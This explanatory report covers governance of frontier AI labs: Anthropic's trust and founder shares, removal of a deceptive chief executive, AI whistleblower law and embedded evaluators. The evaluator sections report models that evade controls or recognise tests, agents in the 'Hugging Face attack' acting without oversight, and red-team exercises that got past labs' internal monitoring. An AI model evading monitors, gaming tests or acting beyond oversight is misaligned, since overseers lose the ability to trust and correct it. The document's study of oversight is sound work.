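A small group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic chooses most of its directors, and its seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. No charity controls the company, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They began trading on Nasdaq the next day, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders have little say in who runs the company. If a chief executive misled the board about safety, the trustees and the co-founders would have to deal with it.

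### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a goal rather than particular people, such as someone's children, as they would in an ordinary trust (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). That goal matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

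Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

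Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they choose. Anthropic has also said that they choose "in consultation with Anthropic". Notice and consultation let management argue against a candidate but not veto one.

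One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most board seats, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees.

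The trustees' main power comes from a single Class T share. This share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the shares were priced, describes the same power. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats requires additional approval. The share has no financial value and no vote on general matters.

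*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company's leaders, but can overrule them only by changing the directors.

Anthropic must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the charter in force before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trustees also receive regular safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Advance notice would help them stop a sale of the company's best model, but they would have to learn about a failed weapons test from a briefing, a reviewer, a director or a staff member.

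### The founders' share

Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class A shares, including those the public bought, together carry the other 49.9%. Issuing more shares does not reduce the founders' percentage.

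Dario Amodei cannot cast these votes alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the co-founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose that three founders want to remove a director, three want to keep that person and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour removal, 60% of the Class F votes will also count towards removal, and the director will be removed.

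In a deadlock like this, the chief executive's other votes would matter more. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities, under agreements attached to the S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic for a period of 90 days. The board would then move to staggered three-year terms, with shareholders electing only about a third of the directors at a time. Under Delaware law, shareholders can usually remove a director with a staggered term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Anthropic could change this default in its charter, but if it applied, shareholders who distrusted a director would have to prove cause or wait for that director's next election.

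### Who could overrule the trust

The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The post quotes an account of the design that calls this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. This power protects investors if the trustees behave foolishly, but it could also protect a chief executive whom the trustees had good reason to dismiss.

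Earlier reports put the required majority at 85% of the votes, but that was before the new share classes, so the figure may no longer apply. In early October, loops found that the charter contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement. Anthropic has since rewritten the charter for the listing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is probably right. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters", and changing the trust could well be one of them. The trustees' protection depends on what proportion of employees must agree. If a bare majority were enough, the founders could probably win easily whenever the staff liked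 the chief executive. Even an 85% threshold might not protect the trustees in a crisis, because about 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

| Who might be removed | Who can do it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's four directors | The trustees | The single Class T share |
| One of the other three directors | Shareholders in a general vote | A majority, which the founders' 50.1% provides |
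| The chief executive | The board | Four votes, if all seven directors take part |
| A trustee | The other trustees | Declining to renew a one-year term |
| The trust itself | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Formerly 85% of votes in earlier reports; that figure may no longer apply |

### If the trustees suspected the chief executive

Suppose a future chief executive tells the trustees that Anthropic's newest model passed a biological weapons test, but an employee tells one of them that it failed. The trustees could ask the chief executive for an explanation and request an outside review, but they have no authority over management, so they could not order an engineer to hand over the test logs.

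The directors they appointed could learn more. Delaware law lets a director inspect a company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the role, and a court can enforce that right. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors the trust had chosen: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could ask for the logs but would probably need a specialist to interpret them.

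If the logs confirmed the employee's account, the board could dismiss the chief executive the same day. Dismissal would take four of the seven votes, so the trust's four directors would all have to agree unless one of the other three voted for it too. If each of the four were 90% likely to vote for dismissal and they decided independently, all four would do so about 66% of the time. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but this would give the chief executive time to rally support.

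Delaware law generally lets a shareholder act by signing a document instead of waiting for a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The trustees might therefore be able to remove a director within a day. Finding a replacement can take much longer. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and loops reported that the seat was still empty in early October.

That vacancy left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. The others were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would have in a vote on his own job. But a tie would still not have been enough to dismiss him, so until the trustees filled the seat, they would have needed the vote of Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

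A dismissed chief executive might also stay on the board. The trust can remove only its own directors, so the chief executive would keep a shareholder-elected seat unless the founders voted against keeping that person. The remaining directors could set up an investigative committee that excluded the former chief executive, but they would still have to work with that person on other matters. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman and Brockman both lost their board seats on the day Altman was dismissed.

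Ordinary shareholders could not reverse the decision, because they cannot vote out the trust's directors. The founders might be able to reverse it with the employees' help. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign because they had no vote on who ran the company. At Anthropic, employees who supported the chief executive might be able to overrule the trustees legally and keep their jobs. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares. This gives them some reason to stay and vote.

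A formal override might take longer than the five days it took OpenAI's board to give way. A Delaware company must usually give shareholders at least ten days' notice of a meeting, though it may allow them to act in writing without one. The trustees could use that time to publish their evidence. But they might give in before any vote if most of the staff were threatening to leave.

Anthropic's suppliers could add to the pressure. Google and Amazon together own about 28% of the company, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Their leverage comes from Anthropic's dependence on them for computing power and financing. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the listing, so a dismissal that drove customers away could delay that money. Zinner notes that having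 such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic also has more money to fall back on than OpenAI did in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale. That would cover the $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year after September, so the directors could probably keep paying for computing power while they investigated. The money would not help much if most of the researchers resigned.

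### The case for the trust and the founders

The best argument for the trust is that its members do not lose money when Anthropic's share price falls. Anthropic (2026) says that they hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. At the $88.91 closing price on 20 November, each co-founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion. If news of a failed safety test cut the price by 10%, each co-founder would lose about $2.1 billion on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still lose more than $400 million on the remaining fifth.

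The trust also prevents the chief executive from choosing most of the board. Khanna and colleagues found that appointments by the chief executive made fraud more likely and harder to detect, so this is an advantage over companies where a founder picks the directors. That advantage is smaller if management strongly influences who becomes a trustee.

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". With 50.1% of the general vote, they can delay a dangerous model even if investors want to sell it. This is a good argument for founder control if the founders are honest and want to be careful. But the same votes could stop investors from replacing a deceptive chief executive if most of the founders remained loyal.

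Founder control does not seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies may find it easier to demand extra votes, so founder control may not have caused the better returns. The figures also don't measure whether the founders were honest with their boards.

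### The case against the trust

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its S-1, so outsiders can now examine the terms. Critics had complained for years that the trust's rules were secret, but that complaint is now largely out of date. On 7 October, loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and on 22 October Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, had described the trust as opaque.

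The trustees' lack of AI expertise is a more lasting problem. Anthropic's S-1 describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

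Good governance skills might still be enough to catch some false claims. A trustee doesn't need to understand AI to notice that the chief executive and the head of testing give different accounts of a result. Stubbs also has long experience of judging scientific evidence. But the trustees might not notice that a test was too easy, so filling the fifth seat with someone who has designed AI tests would help.

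All four trustees have other positions, and much of their safety information comes from Anthropic. They can ask a director or an outside reviewer to check a briefing, but only if they know which question to ask. The trust, like OpenAI's Foundation, could rely less on the company it oversees by employing a few technical staff with direct access to test logs.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to join the company later may be reluctant to confront its chief executive, even without owning shares. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after leaving would remove most of this conflict of interest.

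It is also less clear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can step in because a charity controls the company. According to the 2023 account of Anthropic's design quoted in the forum post, the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust. But a chief executive who was deceiving the trustees would be unlikely to ask a court to make them more vigilant, and stockholders might not know anything was wrong.

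### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other frontier labs belong to companies where one or two founders hold most of the votes. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta develops its own models under Mark Zuckerberg. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June.

| Lab | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader | Who chooses those people |
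|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board | The trust elects four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin can elect with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
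| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | Musk, with a majority of the votes |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta are from 2025 and may have changed slightly as the companies issued shares and the founders sold or gave away theirs.

Hassabis is probably the easiest of these leaders to dismiss. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who could replace him without a shareholder vote or a public explanation. Pichai also controls DeepMind's budget and computing power, so its staff could not easily take the business elsewhere. Pichai's authority would help if Hassabis misled him about safety, but not if Pichai wanted to release the same model as Hassabis and preferred not to ask questions.

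If Pichai misled Alphabet's board, the directors could dismiss him, but Page and Brin could replace the directors. Neither founder is chief executive, so they could judge the evidence without deciding on their own jobs. They would still have a lot of money at stake, and Brin has worked closely on Google's AI models. DeepMind once sought a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

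At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he controls the election of directors. If the board found that he had lied about a safety test and dismissed him as chief executive, he could replace the directors, and the new board could reinstate him. Musk could do much the same at SpaceX, and Holmes once had similar control at Theranos.

Directors at these companies could still help by resigning publicly or telling a regulator what they had found. But they have less reason to investigate, since they would risk their seats to uncover a problem they could not correct for long.

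## Whistleblower channels for AI workers

A whistleblower is a worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the company. An employee can notice that a safety claim is false even at a lab whose founders control the votes and can replace the directors. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees would find it much easier to catch a deceptive leader if that employee told them.

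Suppose an engineer tests her lab's newest model for biological weapons risk in May and records that it failed. In June the lab publishes a report saying it passed. She has to rule out an innocent explanation, find out whether the law protects her, choose someone to tell, and wait for that person to act. The warning could fail at any of these steps, and she could lose her job.

### Noticing the false claim

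The engineer noticed the problem because the lab made its claim in public. If the chief executive had told only the board that the model passed, the engineer would probably never have heard the claim. Labs also limit who can read the results of weapons tests, because the details could help an attacker. But if only six people can read a result, nobody else can notice that someone has misreported it.

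There may also be nothing wrong, since the lab might have added safeguards after May and tested the model again. She can ask her manager in writing which version the report describes. The answer would usually settle the matter within a day or two if the lab is honest, but otherwise asking would reveal her suspicions before she had decided whether to report them.

### Which warnings California protects

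Several leading labs are based in California, where a law called SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California already barred employers from retaliating against employees who reported a suspected breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 created new duties for AI labs, which gave employees more kinds of breach they could report. Large labs may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and they must follow their own published safety frameworks. Labs must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The engineer could therefore report the June claim to the state attorney general with legal protection, if she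 reasonably believed it was false. It is less clear whether a false statement made only to the lab's own board would break SB 53.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a copy of the statute, there must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

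| What an employee might report to the attorney general | Whom SB 53 and the older law protect |
|---|---|
| The lab publicly says a model passed a weapons test that it failed | Any employee |
| The lab has not reported a critical safety incident in time | Any employee |
| A model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, but the lab has said nothing false | Covered employees only |
| Criminals could use a model for a cyberattack costing $2 billion | Probably nobody, because a human would be directing the attack |
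| The chief executive has broken a promise to give the safety team more chips | Probably nobody, unless the promise is in the lab's published framework |

An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack could have argued that the agents were about to carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but would have struggled to show that it might cost $1 billion.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI notes that the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group. Contractors generally have no protection, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

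The law protects whistleblowers more strongly once a case reaches court. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's penalty is only $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. Damages from a lawsuit could cost a lab far more, especially if the employee lost valuable shares.

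### Federal and European law

Most states protect employees who warn of a danger only if the danger also involves a breach of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as an exception. Federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only when they come from government employees. Workers in private companies are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

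Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers, so it would cover many dangers too small to meet California's threshold. It would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to private arbitration of whistleblower disputes. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. As of 20 August, all three were still proposals.

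Congress could also weaken the existing protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft of the Senate bill would override state AI laws. If the final version overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, Californian employees would lose those protections.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It might therefore cover an employee who reports that a listed lab misled investors about safety.

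The European Union's law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects current staff, former employees, and contractors. Whistleblowers who have gone to the authorities can speak publicly if they see no appropriate action within about three months, or immediately if the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity.

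The directive covers breaches of the law rather than dangers in general. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a lab that ignored a serious danger would probably be breaking the law. The engineer in California could also use the European tool, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might do so if no American office had the necessary expertise. But European employment law probably wouldn't stop a Californian company from dismissing her.

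### Getting past the chief executive

The engineer's manager is the easiest person to tell, but the manager ultimately works for the chief executive. At Enron, Sherron Watkins took her warning to the chairman, who sent it to the company's usual lawyers, and the outside directors heard only a vague summary.

SB 53 requires large labs to give covered employees another route, an anonymous process for reporting dangers and breaches. Each lab must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by the chief executive, the lab does not have to share it with the chief executive but must still share it with the other directors.

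A chief executive might still find out. The law removes the duty to show a whistleblower's report to the person it accuses, but does not forbid showing it to them. The engineer may also not know who changed the result. If she writes only that the June report is wrong, she has accused nobody, so the chief executive will receive her message along with the other directors.

How well a reporting channel works depends largely on who receives the reports. LawAI points out that the law does not specify who must run the process, so a lab could assign it to its own lawyers or to an executive whom someone might want to report. The law also does not explicitly bar a lab from trying to identify the sender. If only six people could read a test result, and one of them recently asked her manager about it, the lab could soon guess that she sent an anonymous report about it.

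The labs had some channels before SB 53. In March 2024, OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, together with the results of the WilmerHale review, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the officer in charge of it. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board, but no similar route for complaints about the chief executive.

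The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about the accounts. The committee consists of independent directors, so the chief executive does not decide which complaints it sees. A lab could send safety complaints to independent directors in the same way. At OpenAI, they would naturally go to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. At Anthropic, they could go to the two directors on the safety and risk committee.

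### Waiting for an answer

Suppose the engineer sends a report through the anonymous process on 5 July. The lab must send her an update every month, so she should hear something by early August. But the lab could wait until the end of September, about 12 weeks later, to share her report with the directors. By then the model could have millions of users. A lab could avoid this delay by sending the directors any report about a model's safety within a day.

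The attorney general might not be quicker. When a whistleblower says that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the office has to understand the claim, test it and decide what to do. Transformer reports that the office has said it is hiring an AI expert. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, so the engineer should probably emphasise the false statement in the June report, which is illegal, more than the model's danger, which may be legal.

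An employee may be tempted to go to a newspaper if nobody acts on her report. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. It also offers no reward for reporting, although employees have exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where they are more likely to qualify for a reward, than in other industries.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, speaking publicly could also cost former OpenAI employees their shares. The company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by not signing, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

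The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, with his signature. He had approved the documents but may not have read or remembered those provisions, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. OpenAI apologised, removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

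In June 2024, soon after Vox's report, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked labs for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from talking to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to do so.

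SB 53 now bars a lab from using a contract to prevent covered employees from making the reports the law protects, but does not stop it from paying departing employees to promise not to criticise it in public. The engineer could therefore sign such an agreement and still go to the attorney general, but not to a reporter.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at the company. OpenAI responded the next day.

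OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no more specific reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

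Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

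Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which depends largely on people being able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch and colleagues quote him as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

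Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The researchers also denied leaking information for a news article about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours that a board-level memo had been shared, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

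Both sides could be partly right. Korbak might have told METR something that a written rule did not allow him to share, while believing that his role in the investigation permitted it. The rules in force at the time, his messages to METR and any approval from a manager would probably show whether this happened. OpenAI released none of these records with its statement, and the researchers did not include them in their letter. It is also unclear who decided to dismiss the researchers, and whether the Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand.

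The case could discourage someone who wanted to expose a deceptive leader. In their letter, the researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a few weeks earlier. They asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to place independent evaluators inside the company. They did not accuse Altman or anyone else of lying about safety, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI punished people for exposing a deceptive leader.

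SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if OpenAI had dismissed him only for talking to METR. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but METR is a private nonprofit.

Koch and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblowers, argue that the dismissals contradict OpenAI's promises of openness. On 12 September, Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a White House accord that committed labs to working with outside evaluators, and the dismissals came two days after that. A company can punish an employee who gives evaluators something without permission and still welcome evaluators, though the timing looks bad. The punishment would be fair only if the employee could have known what needed permission.

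Another dismissal shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such disputes. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI denied any connection between her objections and the dismissal, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision would probably not have covered her objections, because they concerned a different kind of harm.

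### Resigning in public

Some employees resign before speaking out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough, and wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build the technology first. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

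Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A remark like this could help expose a leader who told the public that the danger was small and claimed that the lab's experts agreed. Nobody was accusing Anthropic's leaders of this, and they have often spoken about catastrophic risks themselves.

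Coxon's resignation had some political effect. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a 5 October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety.

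But a director could have done little with his warning, because it was mostly a judgment about how the two companies behaved and did not identify a false statement that someone could check against a test log. Someone who resigns also loses access to the evidence. If the engineer left in July, she could describe the May test but would not know whether the lab had misreported the next one.

### Signing a petition

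Employees take less risk when many of them speak together. In July 2026, staff at several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Nolan put the total at more than 1,300 by September. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

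OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss 394 people for signing a statement, but it also had little reason to. The statement criticised no company, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The statement shows that many employees will publicly acknowledge the dangers of AI, but not that they would accuse their own chief executive of hiding one.

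A petition is also a poor way to report a secret. The engineer would have to tell hundreds of colleagues about the failed test before they could sign, and most of them could not check whether she was right. Petitions work better for demands that don't depend on secret evidence, such as a direct reporting channel to independent directors. Collective pressure can also help a chief executive, as it did in 2023 when nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return.

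### Protecting secrets

Labs have good reasons to control what their employees tell outsiders. A careless message could reveal an unfixed security flaw or the details of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. It could also show competitors how a lab trains its models. If a lab let staff share anything they said was about safety, a dishonest employee could use that excuse to sell the lab's secrets.

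Outsiders can't check a safety claim if employees are afraid to answer questions. An evaluator investigating an incident may need to see logs that nobody expected to share, and an employee who has to guess what the rules allow will probably say as little as possible. Vague rules could also benefit a chief executive who wanted to hide something, because nearly everyone who talks to outsiders will have broken one at some point.

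American law already provides a partial compromise. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The engineer could therefore give her test log to the attorney general to show that the June report was false. The protection would probably not apply if the lab had said nothing false and she was worried only that the model was dangerous.

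Labs could settle many of the remaining cases in advance by giving staff, for each investigation, a written list of the outside people they may talk to and the kinds of information they may share. If an employee wanted to share something else, a named person outside the chief executive's office could decide within two working days and record the reason. Korbak would then have known what he could share and with whom, and OpenAI could have pointed to the rule it said he had broken.

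A lab could also require independent directors to review the dismissal of any safety researcher before it becomes final. The lab could still cut off the researcher's access to its systems immediately, so that a real leaker could do no more damage during the review. The directors would see the evidence on both sides and could ask the researcher privately whether the company was keeping anything from them.

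## Outside evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator can question a lab's safety claims without risking a job there. But until recently, most evaluators saw little beyond the model itself. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors who have almost as much access to a lab's staff and systems as an employee, so they can compare what the lab says with its own records. Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

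### What a test of a finished model misses

Suppose a lab reports that its newest model tried to evade its controls in 1% of tests. An outsider could test the finished model, get the same figure and conclude that the report is accurate. An embedded evaluator might learn from the logs that four earlier versions scored between 6% and 9%, and from the engineers that they suspected the newest one had learned to recognise the test. The 1% figure would be correct, but the lab would have good reason to doubt that it reflected the model's behaviour outside the test, and outsiders would not know this.

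Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a lab's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the lab monitors every internal use of the model.

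Outsiders have already found weaknesses in those monitors. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises. In one, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the other, published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which questioning a released model would not have revealed.

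A request for records can also lead a lab to discover something its leaders don't know. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

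### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the unpublished information and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

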